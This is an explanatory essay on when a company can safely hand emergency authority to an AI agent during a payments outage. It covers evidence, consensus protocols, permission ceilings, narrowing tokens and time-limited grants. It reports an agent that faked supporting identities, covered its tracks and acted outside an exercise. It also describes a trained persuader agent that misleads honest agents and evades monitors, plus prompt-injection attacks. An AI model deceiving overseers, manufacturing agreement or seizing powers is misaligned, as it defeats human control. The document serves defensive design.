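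An honest agent can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Suppose one bank has stopped responding. Transactions waiting for its reply stay open and keep their database records locked, which causes other payments to fail. Everything in the database agent's evidence is true, including the 74 matches. But if the agent ends the twelve transactions, new ones will stall in their place, and the service may lose track of payments the bank has already taken. The evidence should therefore include a query that can distinguish between the possible explanations. Here, the network agent could check what each of the twelve transactions is waiting for.

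### Experts who cannot wait

Some real experts will have no records to support their claims. A model that has learned from thousands of outage reports may recognise a pattern without being able to point to the evidence for it. It can write an explanation on request, but it may have made the explanation up after reaching its conclusion. A rule that requires checkable evidence would exclude this agent even when it is right.

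The company can still use its hunch to decide where to look first, because looking carries little risk. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer services, recommends asking for more evidence as an agent's authority grows. It found the research comparatively strong on agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete on agents that make changes.

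Even an expert with good evidence may need time to assemble it. If that takes five minutes, 375 more payments fail and the company loses a third of the $50,000 that a quick repair is worth. Over 300 true claims, this adds up to $5 million. The delay also raises the certainty needed for a handover from 90.9% to 93.8%, because the repair is worth less by then and the possible loss from a wrong handover is unchanged.

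Most of this delay disappears if the company collects the records before anyone asks for them. If the recorder queried all 20 servers for stalled transactions every ten seconds, it would produce 172,800 records a day. By Figuera's figures, signing them would take 78 seconds of computing time, and the receipts would fill about 81 megabytes, not counting the query answers. At 14:03 the checking program could verify the last three minutes of receipts in about a tenth of a second. It could also compare those records with ones from before the outage, which no claimant had selected. If the recorder also logs changes to settings, the other agents can see at once whether the database agent changed a setting at 13:58.

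Tracking data between agents is harder to do quickly. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL made a model read 2.82 times as much text and write 2.73 times as much on a typical task. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes current methods as too slow for many agents that have to respond quickly. The company could limit the strictest separation to handover requests, which are rare, and use simpler labels for everything else.

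Regular queries cover only faults that somebody anticipated. For a new kind of fault, the expert has to work out what to ask, which may take minutes. But the expert would need most of that time to reach a sound diagnosis anyway, and the recorder can sign each answer as it arrives.

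## When confirmation by other agents counts

Signed records can show that the twelve transactions are stalled, but someone still has to decide whether that justifies a handover. The company could let the agents decide, giving the database agent control only if enough of the others confirm its diagnosis. The protection this gives depends on how many agents might be lying or mistaken and whether they would all make the same mistake.

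### Four agents and one liar

Engineers have a standard method for getting computers to agree when some of them may send false information. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty computer may do anything, including sending different false messages to different computers. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that tolerates such faults even when the network delays or loses messages. Castro and Liskov used it to build a file service that ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

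Several computers keep identical copies of a service. One of them, the leader, proposes the order in which they carry out requests, and the others check with one another that they have all received the same proposal. The smallest group that can tolerate up to f faulty computers on a network with unpredictable delays has 3f + 1 computers.

A group needs four agents to decide correctly when one of them may be lying. Suppose the company lets the database, network, security and deployment agents decide, leaving out the billing agent, which gets its figures from the database. The group has to be able to act on three answers, because a liar might never reply. But the missing answer may belong to an honest agent with a slow connection, in which case one of the three answers is the liar's. The two honest answers still outnumber it. A group of three would have to act on two answers, and if one were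 honest and the other false, there would be no majority.

A decision needs 2f + 1 signatures, which is three in this case. Any two sets of three from the four agents share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest agent won't sign two conflicting decisions, so the group can't appoint two leaders at once. If two signatures were enough, the liar could sign for one leader with the network agent and for another with the security agent.

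The group would need seven members to tolerate a second liar, so adding the billing agent would not be enough. Adding it would raise the required number of signatures to four, because two sets of three drawn from five agents may have only the liar in common.

### How leadership changes hands

Members of Castro and Liskov's group take turns leading in a fixed order. Each member starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the group has carried out the request, the member sends the others a signed message asking for the next leader. The next member in line takes over once it has 2f such messages from others, or 2f + 1 counting its own. It must send the whole set to the others so that they can check the signatures.

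No member can therefore appoint itself, and a single faulty member can't force a change of leader unless it is the leader and stops doing its job. In a group of four, the faulty member and one honest member that has timed out waiting for the leader can trigger a change, but they can't choose the next leader. Because the order of leaders is fixed, faulty members can hold the leadership at most f times in a row.

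A company that wants the best-informed agent in charge gives up part of this protection, because the agent claiming authority nominates itself. The signatures also confirm different claims. In the protocol, a member signs that the leader has been too slow, which it can see from its own timer, but an agent in the payments service would be signing that the database agent's diagnosis is right, which it may have no way of knowing.

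The company should still require a fixed number of signatures, as Castro and Liskov's protocol does. They criticise earlier systems that excluded slow members, because an attacker could delay honest members until the others treated them as faulty. A rule that asks for a majority of whichever agents answer within a minute has the same weakness. If an attacker delays the network and security agents' messages, the database agent needs to convince only the deployment agent.

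### Agreement on a wrong answer

The protocol guarantees that all honest members carry out the same requests in the same order. It assumes that they start from the same state and that the same request always gives the same result. Diagnosis doesn't meet these conditions, and honest agents can follow every step of the protocol and still agree on the wrong cause.

Castro and Liskov discuss a small version of this problem. Some values, such as the time a file was last changed, come from a member's own clock rather than the shared state. A faulty leader could send everyone the same wrong time, so the members need their own way to check it. One solution is to collect signed values from 2f + 1 members and take the median. If the network agent counts 80 failed payments in a minute, the security agent counts 82 and a lying database agent reports 5, the median is 80. Whatever the liar reports, the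 median can't fall outside the range of the two honest counts. The company could settle the size of an anomaly this way, but it couldn't choose between explanations such as "stalled transactions" and "a bank has stopped responding", because they have no median.

Agreement also does not make an order harmless. Castro and Liskov point out that a user with permission to change a shared file can fill it with garbage, which every non-faulty replica will then store. They rely on access control to limit this damage. Their protocol also does not keep data private, since a faulty replica can leak whatever it holds. Even if the other agents unanimously refuse the handover, a hostile database agent can still copy the customer records it could already read.

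### When one cause misleads several agents

The limit of f faulty members is realistic only if members fail independently. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend that the machines have different software, operating systems, administrators and master passwords. If all four machines shared a password, an attacker who learned it would control the whole group. Even separately written software offers limited protection. A blog post on their paper, muratbuffalo's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), notes that programmers working on the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

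Text that misleads one agent will probably mislead others that run on the same model. Sharing a log is just as dangerous, even if every agent runs on a different model, because they all read the same false entries.

Ma and colleagues list this problem among thirteen risks in groups of company agents and call it "false corroboration from shared provenance". It occurs when two or more apparent confirmations come from a single source and whoever combines them counts them as independent. In their example, the purchasing, product and finance departments each write a favourable review based on the same dashboard, and the approval then records that three departments independently agreed. This can happen even if the reviewers don't influence one another. Ma and colleagues tested five of the thirteen risks, but not this one, so their work doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

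### What three confirmations are worth

When attackers create anomalies, the company has 300 true claims for every 110 false ones. Suppose each of the other three agents confirms 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so one confirmation doubles the odds that a claim is true. The table shows how much three confirmations change those odds, depending on where the agents got their information.

| Basis of the three confirmations | Odds that the claim is true | Chance that it is true |
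|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 2,400 to 110 | 0.956 |
| Two agents share a log and the third has its own source | 1,200 to 110 | 0.916 |
| All three rely on one log | 600 to 110 | 0.845 |

If all three agents rely on one log and read it the same way, the second and third will confirm the claim whenever the first does, so their answers add no evidence. The company sees three confirmations in every row, but in the last row the chance that the claim is true is below the 0.909 needed for a handover.

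Three confirmations can become too unreliable even if the agents only occasionally depend on the same thing. Suppose the agents normally use separate sources, but in 20 of the 110 false claims the attacker has altered something they all depend on, and all three wrongly confirm the claim. Even if each agent still confirms 40% of false claims overall, a claim with three confirmations has only a 0.876 chance of being true. The company could tolerate at most 11 such cases.

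Castro and Liskov's protocol also requires too few signatures for this decision. The claimant's own signature counts as one of the three, so the claimant needs confirmation from only two of the other three agents. Even if the agents are fully independent, a claim that passes this rule has only a 0.874 chance of being true, because some claims pass despite a refusal, which is evidence against them. Requiring all three confirmations solves that problem, but about 146 of the company's 300 real experts would not get them, and turning those experts away would lose the company $7.3 million in gains. Improving each agent's checks would help more than requiring more signatures.

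### What agents lose by talking first

Agents that start out independent may not stay independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer questions, then read one another's answers and reconsider for up to twelve rounds. In a comparison group, the copies reconsidered equally often without seeing the others' answers.

The researchers calculated ρ, the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. They then worked out how many independent voters would be as good at correcting errors as the three copies, using the formula

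3/(1 + 2ρ).

This gives three voters if the copies' errors are unrelated and one if the copies are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10 voters. Three copies that debated for twelve rounds were worth 1.02 to 1.07, depending on the model, so debate removed nearly all the value of having more than one.

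After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote taken beforehand. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the comparison group. When two copies initially outvoted the third and all three later agreed, they chose the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading other agents' messages, and found that they had often changed their minds before doing any reasoning of their own. With one model, Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the agent's later answer in 65% of the cases where it changed its mind, compared with 22% when it had reconsidered alone. An agent's written reasons for confirming a diagnosis are therefore weak evidence that it checked anything, and a record of the queries it ran is better evidence.

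The agents also responded to descriptions of the speaker. Describing another agent's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied the odds that they chose its answer over their own by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling it a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds by at most 2.2, and made almost no difference for two of the three models. The payments company should hide the claimant's name and record from the agents it asks for confirmation, because its starting odds already include that record. All three models in the study were small, and the size of these effects may differ in larger models.

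### One trained persuader

Discussion is riskier still if one participant has learned to mislead the others. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which three honest agents and one hostile insider discussed exam questions for three rounds. The insider, a small model trained using records of how such agents respond to one another, argued for a particular wrong answer.

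Adding the insider cut the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%, even though only the honest agents' answers counted towards the group's decision. Barring the database agent from voting on its own claim would therefore not protect the payments company from this kind of influence.

Ju and colleagues then tried three existing fault-tolerance defences, which filter or restrict the messages an agent takes into account. Accuracy under attack rose to between 32% and 46%, still far below 69%. A separate model that checked the debates for the insider identified it in only 13% of them. It also flagged an honest agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no insider, so a company could not safely exclude agents based on its output.

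Training the honest agents worked much better. The researchers showed them examples of the attack and rewarded them for answering as they would have without it. The trained agents were right 69% of the time under attack and 71% without one. They also resisted a persuader that other researchers had trained, which had cut the untrained agents' accuracy to 43%.

Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents, so the defence may be less effective against an attacker that adapts. They also did not test whether hardened agents would still listen to a colleague that really knew more, and groups of agents already tend to lose an expert's knowledge by averaging its view with everyone else's. The honest agents all ran on the same small model and had no tools. Agents that can look at records might resist false claims better, since reviewers that opened the records in Ma and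 colleagues' outage test rarely believed the false explanation.

In a second experiment, the agents had to agree on a position on a line. The insider had the most effect when it could message every honest agent and no effect when it could message only one. The payments company could similarly restrict the database agent by having it send its claim to a program that passes on only the parts the other agents need to check.

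### Invented supporters

Counting confirmations also works only if they come from different agents, and an agent can invent supporters. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent created several fake identities to vouch for its own malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It was trying to complete a difficult security exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

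The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But the incident shows that an agent can manufacture agreement without being asked to.

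AISI ran the agents separately, but they were no longer independent once they could read and write in the same public place. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

Invented supporters are easier to stop than persuaded ones. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, every member knows the others' public keys, so a made-up member can't produce a signature that counts. Similarly, the payments company can accept confirmations only from agents on a list it wrote before the incident, and prevent agents from adding to that list. If the database agent then starts three helper programs that agree with it, their confirmations won't count.

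### Asking separately, then comparing

The company should collect the confirmations before the agents discuss the incident. At 14:04 a program could ask the network, security and deployment agents what is causing the failures, without showing them the database agent's message or one another's answers. Each agent would have until 14:05 to send a signed answer with the records it used. The one-minute delay raises the certainty needed for a handover only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.5%.

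Each agent should use data that the others don't. The network agent can check whether payments fail equally often through every bank, as they should if the fault is in the database. The deployment agent can check whether anyone released new software shortly before 14:00, and the security agent can check whether anyone changed the settings. Each finding would also fit other explanations, so one confirmation may do no more than double the odds.

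Agents with different names may rely on the same data. The program should trace every answer back to the source of the original measurement and count sources instead of agents. If the security agent's report is a copy of the database log, it doesn't further confirm another answer based on that log.

Checking with a different model guards against different errors than checking separate data. If an attacker has altered a log, every model that reads it gets the same false information, so confirmation requires separate data. If the data are accurate but easy to misread, copies of one model may all misread them in the same way, and a different model has a better chance of noticing. Ju and colleagues left groups that combine different models for future work, so their results don't show how much using different models helps against a trained persuader.

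The company can measure its agents' independence by giving them simulated outages with false diagnoses. If each agent wrongly confirms 40% of the diagnoses and the errors are independent, all three should confirm the same false diagnosis in about 7 of 110 cases. If this happens in 20 cases, the agents share a weakness, which the company has to find before it relies on their agreement. If an attacker caused the fault, its diagnosis is true, and even fully independent agents will confirm it.

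After all the agents have answered, they can compare their answers, since one may notice an error that another missed. A safe rule is to let discussion cancel a confirmation but never add one. A hostile agent could abuse this rule by talking the others out of supporting a real expert, but the company would then lose only the $50,000 gain from a quick repair, a tenth of what a bad handover costs it.

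## Limits on what an agent can be permitted to do during an incident

An attacker that caused the fault can give a correct diagnosis that the records support and honest agents confirm. The company therefore needs a protection that doesn't depend on judging the claim. One such protection is a ceiling, a limit on an agent's permissions that no claim can raise, however convincing. If the ceiling forbids the database agent from sending customer records out of the company, the agent can't send them during a handover either, whether it is hostile, misled or right about the fault.

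### Why the limit has to be outside the conversation

If the company writes the ceiling into its agents' instructions, the ceiling is only text, and anyone who can message an agent can argue against it. It may also get lost when an agent condenses its history. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the condensed versions kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. They also cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software, so those rules worked only if the model followed them.

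A program between the agents and their tools can enforce the limits instead, by checking every command and refusing those that exceed them. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that nothing an agent reads can widen its permissions if those permissions arrive signed through a separate channel and a program checks the effects of every action. Suppose an agent is permitted to send a summary only to Alice, and an attacker plants text instructing it to copy Bob. The program would refuse the message to Bob. If the permission had covered both people, the planted text could still have caused the agent to send Bob the summary.

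The proof assumes that the checking program knows everything each action can do, which is hard to guarantee for tools that other companies run. Wei and Xiong have not measured their design in a working system. In the payments service, the checking program's settings and keys have to stay outside "production", or a handover would let the database agent remove its own limits.

### A closed list of actions

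The simplest limit is a list of the actions an agent may request. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way for security teams that receive more alerts than they can examine. A language model reads the alerts and chooses among six actions: blocking a network address, stopping a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script from a prepared template. The model supplies only details such as the address. A separate program checks the format of these details, builds the command and scans it for dangerous content. It also limits how many actions it sends out at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

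The researchers staged three kinds of attack, which set off 54 alerts and led the model to request 41 actions. In the first attack, it made 36 requests to block the attacker's address, all of them correct. In the second, it made a request to stop a process, but specified the target in a form that the checking program rejects. In the third, an intruder was using a valid account. The model should have disabled the account, but it made four requests to block an address.

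None of the 41 actions took place, because the researchers had set the system to wait for human approval. The test therefore doesn't measure how much harm the list prevents. The four mistaken requests were for an action the list permits. In the payments service, blocking an attacker's address is useful, but blocking a bank's address could stop every payment through that bank.

Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of the model to catch planted instructions. The unprotected model recognised 25.0% of 200 attacks, and the filter raised this to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. These figures don't measure the effect of the list. The filter raised the typical response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. It still missed 11 attacks, so the company would need the list as well.

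The researchers concede that their list favours containment over repair. The model can block and disable things, but it would need a longer list or a person's approval to install a fix or restore an earlier configuration. The payments company needs repairs, so it has to permit some riskier actions and limit each of them.

### Limits by reversibility and reach

Wei and Xiong divide effects into those that only read data, those that someone can undo with some effort or expense, and those that nobody can undo, such as disclosing data or spending money. An agent may have standing permission for the first two kinds but needs a person's approval each time for the third. The payments company could combine this with a limit on how much of the service an action can affect.

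| Action | Can the company undo it? | Limit during a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Run an approved query | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Change a database setting | Yes, if it saved the old value | One of the 20 servers at a time |
| End a stalled transaction | Only partly, since a bank may already have taken the payment | Only transactions on a signed list |
| Restart every server | No, because payments in progress may be lost | The engineer must approve |
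| Send customer records out | No | Never |

The limits have to depend on an action's effects, because its name can be misleading. For example, changing a setting sounds reversible, but if the change turns off logging, the company can never recover the entries that would have been recorded while it was off.

Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send messages outside the company can leak the records. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that forbids an agent from holding such combinations and checks the rules before anyone uses them. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the system checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that no permitted pair would allow this kind of leak. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another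 rule forbade. A company should look for such contradictions before an outage, because during one they could block a repair.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Limiting each action does little if the system can keep repeating it. Flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, called MCAS, lowered the aircraft's nose when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

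A review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how the original design of MCAS could go wrong. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. Each command could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, but if the sensor kept giving a false high reading, MCAS issued another command five seconds after the pilots had finished correcting the last one. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position, and the design set no limit on the total movement.

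On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Aviation Safety Network reports that the readings from the aircraft's two sensors differed by about 20 degrees from takeoff until the recording ended. One sensor was a replacement that a repairer had miscalibrated. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both accidents, according to the FAA, false data from one sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots could not effectively manage the stabiliser's movements and the many warnings that followed. The FAA's review covers the aircraft's design and leaves open whether maintenance and training also contributed.

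Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, moving the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees in total, and the pilots' corrections no longer reset it. A further limit, based on how far the stabiliser has moved since MCAS first acted, switches MCAS off while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be needed, because the other changes should act first. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by independent experts, found the new design safe and compliant with the rules.

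The original MCAS software could have obeyed its limit of 2.5 degrees every time it activated and still made the aircraft uncontrollable, because the pilots' corrections reset the software and let it activate again. A company would make the same mistake if it only limited a database agent to cutting the number of database connections by 10% at a time. Ten permitted cuts would reduce 200 connections to about 70. The company should instead limit the total change from the value before the incident, and the engineer's corrections must not reset that limit.

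### A budget for the whole incident

A budget limits the total effect of an agent's actions, such as the number of restarts or the amount refunded. Several agents may draw on the same budget at once, so giving each its own allowance doesn't limit the total. As Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two between them.

One proposal is a shared record that checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step, before the action begins. If $20,000 remains and two agents each request a $15,000 refund at the same time, the first reservation leaves $5,000 and the program refuses the second. An agent that retries after a lost reply uses the same reference number, so the refund doesn't happen twice. If nobody knows whether an action took place, the record counts the amount as spent. If the record is unavailable, the program refuses new actions.

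An attacker can get around a per-incident budget by creating more incidents. Even if each bad handover can cost at most $100,000, 100 of them can cost $10 million. Wei and Xiong therefore add a budget that continues from one task to the next. The payments company receives about ten claims in an ordinary month, so it could reserve $100,000 for each handover and allow $1 million a month. An attacker that created 100 anomalies in one month could cost it no more than $1 million. But the company would also have to refuse real experts after the money ran out.

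### Permissions that shrink when agents pass them on

After a handover, the database agent may ask the deployment agent to restart a server, and the deployment agent may start a helper program to do it. The same limit on permissions has to apply to all three.

A system can either keep a list of who may use each resource (an access list) or give agents tokens that permit particular actions (capabilities). *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours tokens because agents may exist only briefly and need to pass permissions to one another. A service can check a signed token, including any spending limit written into it, on its own.

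An agent that passes on a token should be able to reduce the permissions it grants but never expand them. Macaroons, a type of web credential from 2014, let a holder add conditions, such as a time limit, that later holders can't remove. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), some recent designs for agents build this restriction into the token's structure rather than relying only on a check when the token is used.

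In Suresh and Gao's system, a token names the agent, action, resource and purpose. It also sets a number of uses b and an expiry time e. When an agent passes on a permission, a further number d limits how many more times other agents can pass it on. The new token must be for the same action and resource, and its numbers must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Since d falls each time, the chain has to end. Before any action, a separate program checks every link back to the original token.

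Suppose the company lets the database agent restart server 7 up to three times before 14:20 and allows this permission to be transferred two more times. The database agent can let the deployment agent restart server 7 once before 14:10 and allow one more transfer. It can't give permission to restart server 8, or to restart server 7 at 14:30.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies similar rules to where agents may send different kinds of data. In its example, one agent summarises a confidential contract and may send the result to the user or elsewhere inside the company. This agent delegates the formatting to a second agent, which may send the result only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses before the second agent starts.

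Narrowing limits the damage when an attacker takes over an agent partway along a chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) shows that the attacker gets at most the permissions that every agent up to that point held. The same rule can prevent useful help. The network agent can't end transactions, so it can't authorise the database agent to end them, even though the database agent is the specialist. The company has to give that permission to the database agent directly.

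Comparing each token with the one before it doesn't limit the total, because an agent allowed three restarts could allow each of two helpers three. A shared restart budget prevents this. Narrowing later tokens also doesn't fix a first token that was too broad. If the database agent's message persuades the engineer to issue a token for all of production, even a narrower copy may be dangerous. The ceiling therefore has to apply to whoever issues the first token.

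Suresh and Gao tested their system on 949 tasks with planted instructions. The system reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. On tasks without attacks, it lowered the two models' task completion rates by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points. The system also checks where sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, came from, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tokens. In separate scripted tests, the system blocked all nine attempts to widen a passed-on permission or use it in another session. Checking a chain of three levels took about 0.15 milliseconds, so the delay would not matter in an outage.

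Some of the attacks that still worked aimed only to make the agent write a certain reply, which a check on tools can't prevent. A false claim of expertise is also just text, so tokens would not stop the database agent from persuading its colleagues. They would limit what the agent could do afterwards.

Few standards support such permissions yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls narrowing permissions at each step an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Under the A2A protocol, an agent can pause a task to request approval. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open project that builds infrastructure for agents, gives the example of restarting a payments service, but notes that the protocol doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY proposes a token tied to one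 task, action and service, but does not issue one yet.

### How a ceiling lowers the proof required

If the company gains $50,000 (B) when a claimant is right and loses $500,000 (L) when it is wrong, handing over authority is worthwhile only if the claimant's chance of being right is above L/(B + L), or 0.909. Capping the loss at $100,000 lowers this threshold to 0.667. When attackers create anomalies, a typical claimant has a 0.732 chance of being right, so with the cap the company can let it act and gains about $9,800 per handover on average.

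The ceiling may also rule out the best repair. If the remaining options are worth only $30,000, the requirement rises to 100/130, or 0.769, so the typical claimant falls short again and an average handover loses about $4,900. With the loss capped at $100,000, the repair has to be worth at least $36,667 for handovers to break even.

The company can also combine a ceiling with a test of the claimant's knowledge. The table shows the total gain or loss over 300 true claims and 110 false ones, assuming 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones pass. The totals don't include losses from the time the test takes.

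| Ceiling | Every claimant gets control | Only claimants that pass the test get control |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40.0 million loss | $2.5 million gain |
| Loss capped at $100,000, repair still worth $50,000 | $4.0 million gain | $11.3 million gain |
| Loss capped at $100,000, repair worth $30,000 | $2.0 million loss | $5.9 million gain |

If the company uses the test, even the ceiling that spoils part of the repair is better than no ceiling. A ceiling also lets the company rely on a less accurate test. With the loss capped at $100,000 and the repair worth $30,000, the company can tolerate 81 of the 110 false claims passing the test, up from 27 without a ceiling.

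All of this depends on the cap actually limiting the damage. If a permitted action can do more damage than expected, the company will hand over control too easily. When there is no test and the repair keeps its full value, handovers start to lose money once a bad one can cost more than about $136,000.

### Emergencies that need more than the ceiling allows

Some emergencies may require an action that exceeds any limit set in advance. Suppose the security agent reports that an intruder is deleting payment records and that the only remedy is to disconnect all 20 database servers at once. A limit of one server at a time would forbid this. If waiting would cost $2 million when the agent is right, and disconnecting the servers would cost $500,000 when it is wrong, then disconnecting them has the lower expected cost as long as the agent is more than 20% likely to be right.

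However, the $2 million figure comes from the agent that wants the power. If the company makes exceptions for large emergencies, attackers will claim a large emergency every time. If one claim is real and 110 are false, each has less than a 1% chance of being true, and accepting them all would save $2 million but cost $55 million. Before making an exception, the company therefore needs to measure the danger in a way the claimant can't influence.

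The company could ask a person to approve the action. A person can judge a situation nobody planned for, but the engineer takes fifteen minutes to join and may know little about the fault. Wei and Xiong also warn that people who receive too many requests stop examining them. They recommend that each request show the action's consequences and a less drastic alternative.

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the danger of relying on a quick human response. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its accident, the crew faced a similar fault, switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, and landed safely. The chairman of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, said the crews in the two accidents didn't react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, and noted that pilots were facing several alarms at once. The FAA then required that safe flight after any foreseeable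 stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew followed a procedure.

A prepared safe state is a simpler way of running the service that the company has tested beforehand. Any agent can trigger it, so it doesn't depend on a person reacting quickly. On the revised 737 MAX, for example, MCAS switches off when its sensors disagree, and the pilots fly without it. The payments company could prepare a block on deleting or exporting stored records. The block would stop the intruder while payments continued, and it would be easy to lift later.

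Stopping all payments would be a much worse safe state. The service would lose the 920 payments a minute that still succeed, worth about $40,500 at $44 each. After two and a half minutes, the loss would exceed the $100,000 ceiling, and an attacker could trigger the stop to cause that loss. The company has to limit how long a safe state lasts and how often agents can trigger it.

If the danger is new and nobody can approve an action in time, the company has to accept the loss. This is easier to justify for a $2 million loss of records than for a fire near a town. But the New Mexico dispatcher's limit was based on rank, and a sensible limit based on possible harm would have let the crew go at three in the morning. Sending twenty firefighters who turned out not to be needed would have cost very little compared with the fire.

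## Who may open emergency powers, and how they end

A ceiling limits what the database agent can do with production, but not when its wider powers begin or how long they last. An emergency grant temporarily gives an agent wider permissions than normal for one incident. For example, the database agent's grant might start at 14:06, after the other agents have checked its claim, and end at 14:20, after the engineer has joined. A false expert could try to abuse every stage of the grant.

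| Stage | What a false expert would try | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Call a minor fault an emergency | Only a program that reads the banks' counts can declare one |
| Appointment | Appoint itself | The claimant has no say in who gets the grant |
| Use | Pass off a theft as part of the repair | The ceiling applies, and a recorder logs every action |
| Expiry | Carry on after the fault has gone | The grant ends at 14:20, or sooner if failures return to normal |
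| Renewal | Report that the fault may come back | Someone else decides, using new evidence |
| Return | Leave behind a new account or a scheduled task | A program compares accounts, keys and settings with a copy from 14:06 |
| Review | Write the account of the incident itself | The reviewer works from the recorder's log |

### The Roman dictatorship

In the Roman Republic, two consuls normally shared the highest office for a year. In a crisis, the Senate could call for a dictator, and a consul would name one. The dictator had far greater powers than a consul, but his term lasted at most six months, and Romans expected him to resign earlier if he finished the job. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, treat the office as a model in which one body declares the emergency and someone else holds the powers. Ghibu (2022), in *The Concept of Emergency Powers in The Roman Dictatorship*,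 describes the dictatorship as a formal and temporary departure from the legal order that ended when the need passed.

Having a separate program declare emergencies helps because whoever wants the powers has a reason to see an emergency. In the payments example, 85 of the 100 anomalies that attackers created involved no real fault. A claimant that could declare its own emergencies could seek powers in all 100 cases, but one that had to wait for the banks' counts could do so in only 15. This separation works only if the claimant can't alter the figures that the declaring program reads.

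About 90% of the world's constitutions have explicit provisions for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. These provisions specify who can declare an emergency, when they can do so, and who then has which powers.

Rome's limits on dictators eventually failed. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had won civil wars, and nobody in Rome could hold them to the old rules. Unlike the Senate, a company can use a program to withdraw emergency powers at a set time, whether or not the holder cooperates. This works only if the holder cannot change the program, its clock or its list of who holds which powers.

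### When hospital staff declare their own emergencies

Many hospitals let the person who declares an emergency also use the emergency powers. In break-glass access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, a doctor can override the limits on access to a patient's record. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) describes a typical version. The doctor sees a warning, enters a password and a reason, and gets temporary access, which the system logs for a later audit. Hospitals accept the risk of misuse because a strict rule could endanger a patient whose doctor needs the record at once.

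The protection therefore depends on the review. *Fact sheet 14*, part of Norway's security code for health data, requires staff to justify access they grant themselves and hospitals to follow up each case as a departure from the rules. The American Medical Association describes a US version in which a designated employee monitors every use.

Australia's national system, My Health Record, shows how far the use of emergency powers can depart from the rules. Patients can restrict access to their records with a code, which health workers can override if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office found in 2019 that monthly use of the override had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months, though this was only about 0.1% of all access to the system. Only 8.2% of the overrides involved a record that had any restrictions to override. The agency that runs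 the system asked for a written explanation of every use. Some organisations never replied, and some replies indicated possible breaches of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator, the OAIC, published its own study in 2024. It found that health workers had used the override 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 times a month. The OAIC surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it that year, and 272 responded. Of those that answered when asked whether they had used it, 65% said they had not. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs, and over 63% gave no reason that matched the emergency rule.

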